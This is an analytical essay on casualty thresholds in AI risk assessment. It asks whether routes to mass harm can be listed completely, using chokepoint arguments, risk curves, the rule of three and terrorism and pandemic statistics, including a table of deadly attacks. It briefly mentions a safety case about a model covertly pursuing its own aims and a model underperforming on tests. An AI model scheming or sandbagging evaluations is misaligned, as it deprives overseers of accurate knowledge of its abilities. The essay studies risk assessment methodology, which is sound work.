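# Casualty thresholds and whether the routes to mass harm can be listed completely

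## What a casualty threshold and a closed list of routes are

A casualty threshold is the number of deaths, or of deaths and serious injuries, at which a given law, policy or study counts a harm as catastrophic. The number determines which causes an assessor has to consider. A truck can kill more than fifty people but not a million, because it does its damage once and in one place. A pathogen might reach a million because it copies itself and passes from person to person, which is why the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Catastrophic AI misuse*, worries more about biological weapons than about any other new means of destruction.

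Casualty thresholds now matter in AI testing because companies that build the most capable models test whether a model could help someone kill a great many people. Nobody can test for every conceivable harm, so the testers work from a list. Some assessors argue that only a few ways of killing on a very large scale are physically possible, so the list can be both short and complete.

A route is a type of event that could kill many people, such as arson, a pandemic or nuclear war. A list of routes is closed if its maker claims that no other route can reach the casualty threshold. Some lists are closed only by definition, because a law or policy counts no other routes even if others could reach the threshold. A chokepoint is a material, skill or facility that a route requires and that is scarce enough to guard. Fissile material, which every nuclear weapon needs and few states can produce, is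 the standard example.

Writers on AI safety more often use "threshold" for a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards to a model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, complain that companies have set these ad hoc and with little justification. The two kinds of threshold are connected because a developer has to decide how bad an outcome must be before asking what ability would make it possible. A casualty threshold also doesn't specify how likely the outcome may be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks OpenAI down for attaching no probability to any specific risk, although the company gives a figure for severe harm.

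### The chokepoint argument

The case for a short list, written out in full, has four steps.

1. Killing more people than the threshold requires one of a few mechanisms.
2. Each of these mechanisms has a chokepoint.
3. Assessors can test whether an AI model helps anyone past each chokepoint.
4. So a model that passes those tests, by giving no such help, cannot contribute to mass harm.

Parts of this reasoning appear in company documents. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how it tests and releases its models, OpenAI says it believes that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. This is close to step 1, though it concerns what models can do rather than mechanisms of death. For each area it tracks, OpenAI then writes a threat model, an account of how the harm would happen, and sets measurable levels of ability, which corresponds to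 step 3. The company added in April 2025 that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy "in the areas tracked". That qualifier makes its conclusion much narrower than step 4.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same order of work, with threat modelling first, capability thresholds derived from it, and tests last. It adds that testers must draw out the model's full ability. If a model performs below its best in a test, the result shows little about any route, listed or not.

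Step 2 has some simple arithmetic behind it. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of stages, all of which must succeed. If *p*₁ is the chance of getting through the first stage, *p*₂ the chance of getting through the second given success in the first, and so on, then the chance of completing the whole chain is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ.

If one stage has a chance of 0.01, *P* can be no more than 0.01, even if an AI model raises every other factor to 1. A real chokepoint is so valuable to an assessor because a model may help a great deal elsewhere in the chain and still change the outcome very little.

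The same paper gives a reason for caution about step 3. Anterola and colleagues find that existing tests in biology focus heavily on what a model knows, and that some of the stages that depend on practical skill have no agreed test. An assessor may therefore know where a chokepoint is but lack a good way to find out whether a model helps anyone get past it.

### The number missing from step 1

The claim in Step 1 that "killing more than *N* people requires one of a few mechanisms" is neither true nor false until *N* is specified. It is at least arguable if *N* is a million, but if *N* is fifty, the truck is a counterexample to most short lists. A list that is complete at fifty is also complete at a million, but one that is complete at a million may omit many routes at fifty.

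Safety assessments sometimes omit the casualty threshold. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The company claimed that one of its models lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, but it did not define severe harm. The reviewers concluded that they could not review the claim without a definition, so they defined severe harm as a single incident causing 100 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or losses above $1 billion.

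An unstated casualty threshold can also determine which routes are discussed. A footnote in *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay mainly about biological weapons, excludes AI help with a bomb attack as not potentially catastrophic. That is reasonable for harm on the scale of a pandemic, but a threshold of fifty casualties would require including bombs.

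The thresholds in use vary widely. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on developers of advanced AI, starts at more than fifty people, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands. Baum (2009), a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, reports that the book's editors, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, put the line at roughly ten million deaths. Ezra Karger, who worked on a forecasting tournament about such risks, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the forecasters answered questions about the death of a tenth of humanity.

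| Casualty threshold | Source |
|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | California Legislature |
| Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | OpenAI |
| Roughly 10 million deaths | Bostrom and Ćirković, in Baum |
| At least 10% of the world's population dead within five years | Karger, in 80,000 Hours |

With about eight billion people alive, the last row means some 800 million deaths, sixteen million times the number in the first. Other texts give figures between these two. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophic harm.

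Thresholds also differ in what they count. An event with ten deaths and sixty serious injuries is above a threshold of fifty if injuries count, but far below it if only deaths do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets its threshold at about a tenth of the world's population "affected", which could mean far fewer deaths than Karger's threshold of a tenth.

A graded scale is an alternative to a single casualty threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests bands of severity that might run from ten deaths to ten million. Such a scale does not define where catastrophe begins, but it requires assessors to specify which band a claim about routes applies to.

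### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose that a tester has checked a model against every route on the list and found no meaningful help with any of them. Leaving overlaps between routes aside, the risk that the model contributes to mass harm is

*R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ + *u*,

where each *r* is the risk through one listed route and *u* is the risk through everything that the list omits. Clean results are a reason to lower the *r* terms. If the list is complete, *u* is zero and the result is evidence that the model is safe at that threshold. If the list is incomplete, the tester has learned something about the listed routes but cannot call the model safe, because the tests did not measure *u*.

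The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case drew up their own account of how the model could cause severe harm and compared it with the company's. They reasoned that any credible pathway missing from the company's threat model would weaken the case.

A model too weak to help with the listed routes is probably weak in general, so a clean result is also some evidence that it can't help with unlisted routes that are at least as demanding. It is much weaker evidence about easier routes, which a lower threshold tends to bring in. A model can fail every question about virology and still be able to help a person with a simpler plan. A test built for the harder routes also doesn't measure whether that help would add anything to what the person could do alone.

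Raman and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach full coverage soon. They call models of all possible risk scenarios "extremely difficult to develop" and, following earlier work by Leonie Koessler and colleagues, advise starting with a limited number. They also relay a rule that the threshold should be stricter the fewer scenarios an assessor has analysed. In the sum above, this means accepting that *u* is above zero and setting a tighter limit on the listed routes to leave room for it. The rule seems sensible, but it requires at least a rough idea of the size of *u*. If the unlisted routes alone carry more risk than anyone would accept, tightening the limit on the listed ones cannot make the total acceptable.

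Clean results are also no longer normal in some areas. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 OpenAI classified its model GPT-5.5 as "High" in cybersecurity, a level that requires safeguards before release, and treated it as High for biological and chemical threats too. The developer of such a model can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, so it has to argue that its safeguards will prevent it. The list of routes still matters because a developer designs safeguards against the routes it has thought of.

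### Few, known and guardable

People who defend a short list often treat three claims as one: that the routes are few, that assessors know all of them, and that somebody can guard each one. None of these claims implies the others. The truck is a single, familiar route, but it has no real chokepoint because trucks are everywhere and ordinary life depends on them.

The number of routes depends partly on how finely one divides them. Chin considers six catastrophic AI risks and counts all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* has eight entries for weapons technologies alone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites a study in which 272 researchers ranked 24 risks from AI. Chin surveyed earlier overviews of the subject and found their coverage and categories "fairly subjective".

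Broad entries make a list shorter and probably easier to complete, but each entry then covers many different things to test. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, covers one scenario, an epidemic caused deliberately by an individual or a very small group. GovAI calls this a single narrow pathway and warns that other biological threats need their own analyses. A test that found no danger in that scenario would not rule out danger from biology as a whole, even though biology may be only one entry on the list. An assessor who wants one test to settle a whole entry has to divide the entries finely, which makes the list long.

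The claim that all the routes are known is harder to support. *AI and Cheap Weapons* separates wider access to existing weapons of mass destruction from AI help with the design of new ones. An assessor can list existing weapons, but can include a weapon that nobody has designed only under a general heading, which doesn't identify a chokepoint. The Center on Long-Term Risk includes long-term entries such as nanoweapons and orbital weapons, but these are guesses about what might one day exist.

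OpenAI allowed for the problem in the first version of its framework, in 2023. The Decoder reported that the company undertook to look for "unknown-unknowns" as well as the four categories it had named. Raman and colleagues also describe their eight categories as non-exhaustive. Agreement about the worst danger is weaker evidence that a list is complete than it may appear. When Axios asked AI leaders for their biggest fear, almost all of them named a pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. They could agree on the top-ranked route and still have missed the fifth or the tenth, which a closed list must also include.

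Whether a route can be guarded depends on the kind of chokepoint it has. *AI and Cheap Weapons* treats weapons limited mostly by expertise as a greater concern than those limited by materials. An AI model can supply expertise but not scarce materials, so a chokepoint made of skill may weaken as models improve, and an assessor who relies on it has to keep testing whether it still holds. The forum essay on catastrophic misuse argues for physical controls. If the dangerous step still needs special equipment or controlled materials, governments can monitor those even if the safeguards inside AI models fail.

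Some apparent chokepoints have ways around them. Anterola and colleagues point out that a stage with several substitutes does not behave like a single barrier. If any one of the substitutes is enough, and each works independently with its own chance, the chance of getting through the stage is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₘ).

If a stage has three independent substitutes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 27%. Closing one completely still leaves 19%. An assessor who gives this stage a 10% chance will understate the danger, and a government that guards only the best-known substitute will get less protection than it expects.

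According to the forum essay, guarding chokepoints would stop working if the path to catastrophe became cheap, local, fast and hard to detect. Its author thinks this is very unlikely for the near-term misuse the essay considers, where physical chokepoints still seem to matter. That judgement is about pandemic-scale harm, though, and at a threshold of fifty casualties a truck attack already comes close to meeting all four conditions.

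## How a number of deaths selects some routes and drops others

Let *T* be a casualty threshold counted in deaths, and let *R*(*T*) be the set of routes able to kill at least *T* people in one event. An event that kills a million people also kills fifty, so every route in *R*(1,000,000) belongs to *R*(50) as well. In general,

if *T*₁ < *T*₂, then *R*(*T*₂) ⊆ *R*(*T*₁),

where ⊆ means that the first set lies wholly inside the second. Raising the threshold can remove routes from the list but cannot add any. How many it removes depends on what "able to" means, and the phrase has at least three reasonable readings.

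### Three readings of "able to"

On the narrowest reading, a route can reach *T* only if it has already done so. Anyone can check a list made this way against the record, but the record is short. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. In their data, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, and the next largest killed about 500. An assessor using this reading in 2000, with a threshold of 1,000 deaths, would have left terrorism off the list. Yet Clauset and Woodard found much the same chance of an event on that scale when they used only data from before the attack, so the sizes of smaller attacks already gave some reason to expect a far larger one.

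A wider reading of the threshold includes any route that could physically kill enough people, even if it never has. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than a thousand people. None killed more than about 150 million, so a threshold of 800 million deaths, a tenth of humanity, excludes pandemics if a route must already have killed that many. The wider reading includes them, because the only firm upper limit Cirillo and Taleb recognise is the number of people alive, which was 7.7 billion in 2020.

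On the third reading, a route belongs to *R*(*T*) if its exceedance rate, the number of events a year with a toll of at least *T*, is high enough to matter. The assessor therefore has to choose a cut-off rate as well as a toll. Insurers use a similar measure, the chance that losses within a set period exceed a given level. *Pandemic risk*, which applies the method to influenza, cites a modelling exercise that put the annual chance of an outbreak on the scale of 1918 at between 0.5% and 1%.

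The result of that second choice can depend on which statistical model is used. Clauset and Woodard fitted four models to the sizes of terrorist attacks. These gave an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack as large as New York's in the forty years, or about 0.3% to 1.1% a year if spread evenly. With a cut-off of once a century, terrorism on that scale makes the list under only one of the four models, and the data were too sparse to show which model was right.

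All three readings can be shown on what Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call a risk curve, which plots each level of damage against the chance of at least that much damage. The first reading concerns only how far along the curve past events have reached. The second concerns the point where the curve ends, which Kaplan and Garrick label the maximum possible damage. The third concerns the height of the curve at *T*.

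AI developers seldom give enough information to tell the readings apart. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly use a model's capabilities as a proxy for risk and do not state how likely and how severe a harm would be. If a developer's list omits a route, a reader may not know whether the developer thinks it impossible or just too unlikely to include.

### Two invented routes

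A small example with invented numbers shows how differently two routes can respond to the same threshold. Route A causes 100 events a year that kill ten or more people, and large events are much rarer than small ones. Route B causes only 0.1 such events a year, or one a decade, but its events vary far more in size. Their exceedance rates, for tolls of ten and above, are

A: 100(*T*/10)⁻²

B: 0.1(*T*/10)⁻⁰·⁵

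| Toll *T* | Route A, events a year | Route B, events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.0003 |

Raising the threshold can reverse which of two routes is more frequent, even if neither route changes. At a threshold of fifty deaths, route A is about ninety times as frequent as route B. At a thousand they are equally frequent, and at a million route B is about 30,000 times as frequent as route A.

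The exponents account for this, because each tenfold increase in the toll makes route A's events a hundred times rarer and route B's only about three times rarer. Estimates from real data differ less, but in the same direction. On the main curve that Clauset and Woodard fitted to terrorist attacks, events become about 25 times rarer with each tenfold increase. For epidemics that kill more than about 200,000 people, Cirillo and Taleb's central estimate implies a factor of about four, with a wide margin of error.

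Suppose the assessor sets the cut-off at one event in a thousand years. Route A then drops off the list when the threshold reaches about 3,200 deaths, and route B when it reaches 100,000, so neither is listed at a threshold of a million. With a cut-off of one event in ten thousand years, route A stays on the list until the threshold reaches 10,000 deaths, and route B until it reaches ten million. Two assessors who agree on the threshold and on every fact about both routes can therefore produce different lists if they choose different cut-offs.

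The nesting of *R*(*T*) also depends on using the same frequency cut-off at every threshold. An assessor might reasonably ignore fifty-death events that happen less than once a decade, but count million-death events that happen as rarely as once in ten thousand years. The list at fifty then contains only route A, and the list at a million contains only route B. Route B appears at the higher threshold because the assessor also lowered the cut-off.

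### Negligible and impossible

Route A's rate at a million deaths is one event in a hundred million years. The formula gives a rate above zero at every toll, so route A stays on the list if "able to" means physically possible, even though most people would call this rate negligible. To remove it, the assessor has to add a physical cap on deaths. For example, every event of this kind might happen at a single place where no more than 50,000 people are ever present.

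The cap has to come from knowledge of how the route works, because records of past events seldom reveal it. Cirillo and Taleb compare a curve that stops at a remote maximum with one that continues forever. The two are practically identical until close to the maximum, where no events have yet happened. Taken at face value, their epidemic data suggest that the average death toll is infinite, which is impossible in a finite population. They correct for this with a method from *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), which they developed for war deaths.

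A cap on deaths per event can greatly affect a route's average toll even if no recorded event has come near it. If route B were capped at one million deaths per event, it would kill about 630 people a year on average. With a cap of eight billion, the average would be about 57,000. A century of records could easily look the same in both cases, since even under the higher cap, events above a million deaths come only about once in three thousand years.

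A physical cap is also only as reliable as the argument for it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *S* is the soundness of the argument, then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *S*) *P*(*S*) + *P*(*X* | not *S*) *P*(not *S*).

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if it were, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a probability of one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. One in a thousand is probably too low for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the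 scrutiny that leading journals apply, and a paper can be seriously flawed without being retracted.

With the same two allowances, the probability of route A at a threshold of a million deaths is about one in a million a year. This estimate is almost the same whether the first term is 0.00000001 or, with a cap, exactly zero. Route A would still be about three hundred times rarer than route B, so an assessor could sensibly give it little attention at that threshold. Leaving it off a list presented as closed would need more justification, because such a list also treats the chance of a mistake as zero.

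Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated risk is already close to zero, almost any correction raises it, though they accept that for ordinary probabilities a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than calculated. They add that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the problem. An assessor with two unrelated reasons to think that a route cannot reach a million deaths is in a much better position than one with a single reason, however good.

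### What quiet years can show

A high threshold may leave only two or three routes on a list, but that is no evidence that the list is complete. Kaplan and Garrick discuss this objection to the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear power plants. In their paraphrase, the critic accepts the scenarios that the analysts identified but worries about those they never thought of. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2017) report a later instance of the complaint, in which Finland's nuclear regulator found that the scenario methods for a planned waste repository might lack "comprehensiveness".

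Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability as they would for any category. They concede that this looks like a logical trick, but argue that analysts always have one piece of evidence about the new category, which is that none of its scenarios has happened yet. If one had, the analysts would have listed it by name. They propose to weigh that evidence with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new information.

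A simpler calculation gives a rough upper limit. Suppose the unlisted routes together have the same chance *p* of reaching the threshold every year, and the years are independent. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A record of *n* quiet years is strong evidence against any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a limit of *p* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

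Eighty years without a sudden event that kills a million people, roughly the period since the Second World War, give an upper limit of 3/80, or almost 4%, on the annual rate of such events, with 95% confidence. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which applies this "rule of three" to medical trials, warns that a count of zero does not prove a treatment harmless and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. Nobody would have overlooked a million sudden deaths since 1945, so the weakness here is that the record is short.

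The limit is more reassuring at low thresholds than at high ones. An extra 4% a year is tiny beside route A's four events a year at fifty deaths, but it is more than a hundred times route B's rate at a million deaths. An assessor would need nearly ten thousand quiet years to bring the limit down to route B's rate. So at high thresholds, where a short list looks most plausible, the historical record provides the weakest evidence that the list is complete.

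Nuclear engineers such as Kaplan and Garrick can pool the experience of similar plants. If a hundred plants run for thirty years without an unlisted accident, they provide 3,000 plant-years of evidence, enough to lower the limit to one in a thousand per plant-year. Researchers can't pool evidence this way for global catastrophes, because there is only one world to observe.

A very long survival record can replace a list of hazards. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) doubt that anyone could confidently list every natural hazard to humanity. They instead use the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived to conclude that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes, known or unknown, is probably below one in 87,000. The calculation is biased because only a surviving species can make it, but in their simplest model,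 correcting for this raises the limit by less than a factor of two. They say that no similar guarantee exists for dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological warfare.

Both assumptions behind the rule are questionable for human conflict. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) found in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* that severe attacks are correlated in time. If dangerous years cluster, eighty quiet years may amount to a few lucky stretches, and they give less information than eighty independent years would.

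The assumption of a constant rate fails when a danger is growing. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* cites an estimate by Meadows and colleagues that spillovers, in which a virus passes from animals to people, have become about 5% more frequent each year since 1940. Better detection may explain part of the increase. If the rate of some unlisted route grew as fast, eighty years without an event would provide only as much evidence about today's rate as 21 such years at a constant rate. The upper limit on today's rate would rise from almost 4% to nearly 15% a year.

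New technology can make most of the record irrelevant. If a route first became possible five years ago, only those five years count, and they are compatible with an annual chance of up to 45%. A route that becomes possible next year has no record. Clauset and Woodard say their assumption of a constant process is unlikely to hold in the long term, partly because of technology. *Extinction of the human species* predicts that further breakthroughs will make more devastating weapons possible.

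The difficulty is more basic for an AI test, because the test is meant to find out whether a model makes mass harm more likely. An assessor who dismisses unlisted routes because they have not caused mass harm so far has assumed that the model makes no difference to them. A defender of the short list can reply that the list is based on physics and biology, not on past events. That is a better argument, but the chance that it is flawed then becomes the main source of doubt.

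### How finely to divide the routes

Kaplan and Garrick observe that the entries in a risk analysis are categories. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. Similarly, "pandemic" is one route if it means any disease that spreads around the world, but thousands if each pathogen or strain counts separately. The grain of description is how finely an assessor divides routes.

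Whether a route passes the threshold can depend on how broadly it is defined. Cirillo and Taleb's table starts at 1,000 deaths, so it omits Middle East Respiratory Syndrome, which had killed 858 people. The disease falls below the threshold if it is counted as its own route, but it would be included if all epidemics were counted as one route, which has killed tens of millions.

Dividing a route finely can also remove it from the list entirely when the assessor uses a cut-off rate. Route B reaches 1,000 deaths once a century. If it consists of a hundred equally dangerous pathogens, each reaches that number once in ten thousand years. With a cut-off of once in a thousand years, "pandemic" stays on the list as a single entry, but all hundred pathogens drop off if the assessor enters them separately, even though the total danger is the same. Applying the cut-off to the combined rate avoids this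 mistake, but the assessor has to know which entries to combine.

Broad headings can make a list look complete without making anything on it easier to guard against. A vaccine against one virus may do nothing against another, even if both fall under the heading "pandemic".

Clauset and colleagues sorted the attacks in a terrorism database by weapon into five named types and a sixth, "other", for unconventional and unknown weapons. The "other" category guaranteed that the scheme covered every attack. About 9% of the attacks fell under it, including those of 11 September 2001, one of which was the deadliest in the database. An analyst could have classified the 11 September attacks correctly without being any better prepared for them.

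### One incident or the sum of many

If a thousand separate incidents kill fifty people each, 50,000 people die, but no incident passes a threshold of "more than 50 in a single incident", the kind of wording some laws use. All thousand would pass if each killed one more person.

The effect is large for a route made up mostly of small events. Route A kills about 2,000 people in an average year. About 1,600 of them die in incidents with fewer than fifty deaths, so a threshold of fifty deaths per incident excludes four fifths of the deaths. If a new technology made route A's events 50% more common at every size, about 1,000 more people would die each year, but events that kill a thousand or more would rise only from 1 to 1.5 per century.

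Pandemics are different because a few events account for most of the deaths. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the median epidemic killed 76,000 people and the average was 4.9 million. Their figures imply that the single deadliest one caused about two fifths of all the deaths. An assessor who used a threshold per incident would therefore count nearly all the harm from pandemics but very little of the harm from route A.

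There is still a case for counting single events. Cirillo and Taleb object to comparing epidemics with car accidents. One infection causes others, so the total can grow explosively, whereas car accidents are largely separate and their yearly total is fairly predictable. An assessor worried mainly about sudden losses on a scale society has never had to absorb has good reason to look at the largest events, but someone who wants to know how many people a technology will kill needs the total across all events.

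Whether deaths reach a threshold also depends on what counts as one event. Cirillo and Taleb count the Antonine plague, which lasted from 165 to 180, as a single event with about 7.5 million deaths. That is below a threshold of ten million, although the same share of today's population would be about 283 million people. The terrorism database counts each attack on one target, in one city, on one day as a separate event. It therefore records the attacks of 11 September 2001 as three events, the largest of which killed 2,749 people. Clauset and Woodard give a combined toll of nearly 3,000, so a threshold of 2,800 deaths would include the attacks if they were counted as one event but exclude them if they were counted as three.

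## Which kinds of attack have killed fifty, a thousand or more

Vehicles, firearms, arson and explosives are all widely available, and attackers have used each of them to kill more than fifty people at once. There are therefore plenty of counterexamples to a short list of routes at that threshold, but far fewer at a thousand. The table gives commonly reported tolls for some of the best-known deliberate attacks by non-state actors (people or groups not acting for a government).

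| Level | Place and date | Kind | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | Las Vegas, October 2017 | Firearms | 60 |
| Over 50 | Utøya, Norway, July 2011 | Firearms | 69 |
| Over 50 | Nice, July 2016 | Vehicle | 86 |
| Over 50 | Oklahoma City, April 1995 | Explosives | 168 |
| Over 50 | Daegu, South Korea, February 2003 | Arson | 192 |
| Over 50 | Air India Flight 182, June 1985 | Explosives | 329 |
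| Over 50 | Abadan, Iran, August 1978 | Arson | Over 400 |
| About 500 or more | Sinjar, Iraq, August 2007 | Explosives | About 500 |
| About 500 or more | Mogadishu, October 2017 | Explosives | 587 |
| Over 1,000 | Rwanda, April 1994 | Massacre | 1,180 |
| Over 1,000 | Tikrit, Iraq, June 2014 | Firearms | 1,100 to 1,700 |
| Over 1,000 | Southern Israel, October 2023 | Mostly firearms | About 1,200 |
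| Over 1,000 | New York, September 2001 | Hijacked aircraft | 2,749 |

Sources differ on several of these figures. The security news site HSToday gives more than 400 deaths for Abadan, while Johnston's Archive's *Map of worst terrorist attacks worldwide* gives 477. Clauset and Young, in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, put the toll in New York at 2,823. None of these differences moves an attack to another level, but decisions about what to count can. Clauset and Woodard note that the Rwandan massacre appears in the Global Terrorism Database (GTD) but not in the RAND-MIPT database, their main source, because the GTD's broader definition includes some genocidal and criminal events. The massacre was part of a genocide involving the Rwandan state, so it's doubtful whether it counts as a non-state attack.

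The attack of 7 October 2023 took place at many sites. The RAND-MIPT rule of counting each site separately would split it into many events, none of them near a thousand deaths.

### One attacker and many

A single person carried out each of the attacks in Las Vegas, Utøya, Nice and Daegu, and the deadliest killed 192 people. The attacks that killed more than a thousand people all involved organised groups. Nineteen hijackers took part on 11 September 2001, and thousands of attackers on 7 October 2023. In Tikrit, an armed group that had just taken territory killed its captives.

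These cases show that one person can kill between fifty and two hundred people, and that a group can kill several hundred. They don't establish a physical limit, since a lone attacker might one day kill more. But the claim that one person with ordinary means could kill thousands in one attack is a prediction that goes beyond these cases, and anyone who makes it should give a reason.

"Countless routes" is also imprecise, because the attacks in the table fall under half a dozen headings, and a list that covered them all could be short. Guarding against everything on it would be much harder, since attacks with fire or a truck have no single point at which they could all be stopped.

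### How often attacks reach each level

The GTD, maintained by the START research consortium at the University of Maryland, gives a better idea of frequency than a handful of famous cases. START's *Mass-Fatality, Coordinated Attacks Worldwide, and Terrorism in France* (2015) counts 176 occasions between 1970 and 2014 on which terrorists killed more than 100 people in one country on one day. From 2000 onwards, such days occurred in 25 countries, especially Iraq and Nigeria. HSToday's account of the report gives an average of 4.2 a year from the Abadan fire until 2013, and 26 in 2014.

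An occasion in this count can combine several attacks. Four unconnected attacks that killed thirty people each would qualify if they happened on the same day in the same country, although none would meet a threshold of fifty on its own. The total of 176 therefore measures how often terrorism kills on this scale in one country in a day, not how often a single attack does.

Attacks that kill a thousand or more people are very rare. Clauset and Woodard found 38,255 deadly attacks in the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2007. The second deadliest, after the September 11 attack on New York, was a massacre in Rwanda that killed 1,180 people, so a threshold of a thousand is close to the top of the recorded range.

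The GTD excludes state terrorism, lawful warfare and violence without a political or ideological motive, including most American school shootings and killings over personal disputes, according to Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths* (2023). The man who set the fire in Daegu had no political aim, so his attack appears to fall outside the definition even though it killed more people than the Oklahoma City bombing. An assessor estimating how many people a route can kill has to add such cases, because the motive doesn't change how many people a fire kills.

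Comparisons over time are also difficult because START widened its news sources and began using machine learning to find relevant articles. It warns that comparing 2011 directly with 2012 probably overstates the increase in attacks.

### The curve behind the tolls

Clauset and colleagues asked whether the largest attacks follow the same pattern as ordinary ones. By June 2006 their database held more than 28,000 events, of which 10,878 had killed or injured at least one person. The 9,101 deadly attacks killed an average of 4.35 people. The standard deviation was 31.58, about seven times the average, which suggests that a few very large attacks account for much of the variation.

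They fitted a power law, a curve on which the frequency of attacks with *x* deaths falls in proportion to

*x*^−*α*,

where *α* is the scaling exponent. The share of attacks with at least *x* deaths then falls in proportion to *x*^−(*α*−1). A smaller exponent means a heavier tail, in which very large attacks are less rare relative to small ones. Because real data usually follow such a curve only above some minimum size, they estimated the minimum along with the exponent, and then measured the largest gap between the fitted curve and the observed one.

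The exponent was 2.38 for deaths, starting from attacks with twelve deaths, and 2.48 for deaths and injuries combined, starting from attacks with 47 casualties. Both curves fitted well, but the fit for injuries alone was weaker. Clauset and colleagues concluded that the deadliest attacks need no special statistical explanation, although they accept that people may organise such attacks differently from small ones.

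Clauset and Woodard later used an exponent of 2.4 and found 994 attacks with at least ten deaths between 1968 and 2007. The number expected to reach a toll of *T* is then roughly

*N*(*T*) = 994(*T*/10)⁻¹·⁴.

This gives about 104 attacks with fifty or more deaths in forty years, four with 500 or more, 1.6 with 1,000 or more, and 0.06 with 10,000 or more. At the same rate, an attack of that last size would happen about once in six centuries. The RAND-MIPT data contain one attack with more than 1,000 deaths and one with about 500, so the curve is not far off, but two events are too few to check it well.

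The estimated probability of an attack as large as New York's depends on the data as well as the curve. The 11% to 35% range came from the RAND-MIPT database. When Clauset and Woodard used the GTD instead, they got 53%, with a 90% confidence interval from about 12% to 85%. The curve also fitted the GTD less well, possibly because its sources often report round numbers such as 100 or 200 deaths. Clauset and Woodard take the result as further evidence that the attack was not a statistical fluke. That seems fair, since even the bottom of the interval is well above zero, but the interval is too wide to support much more.

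Their forecast for 2012 to 2021 depended heavily on the number of deadly attacks. With about 400 a year, the chance of at least one as large as New York's was 4% to 12%. At the 2007 level of about 2,000 a year it was 19% to 46%, and with 10,000 a year it was 64% to 94%. No attack in that decade killed as many people, which is consistent with the first two scenarios and does not rule out the third. In this calculation, anything that made ordinary attacks more common would also make a very large one more likely, provided the shape of the curve stayed the same.

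*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a published comment, questions forecasts made this way. It gives the example of a forecaster in 1864 who uses past data to predict how many American presidents will be killed in office over the next forty years. The forecast would be zero, but assassins killed three. The comment acknowledges that the example is not conclusive, and points to models in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of others. *N*(*T*) does not include this effect.

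*Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) applies a model of that type to the RAND data, using worldwide deaths for each day from 1968 to 2009. It calls 11 September an "extremely large outlier". The phrase describes a point on a graph of daily deaths and need not contradict Clauset and Woodard, because one day's deaths can far exceed every other day's and still fit a heavy-tailed curve. The paper also attributes most of the later rise in deaths to the insurgency in Iraq, which is a reason to doubt that one steady process generated the whole record.

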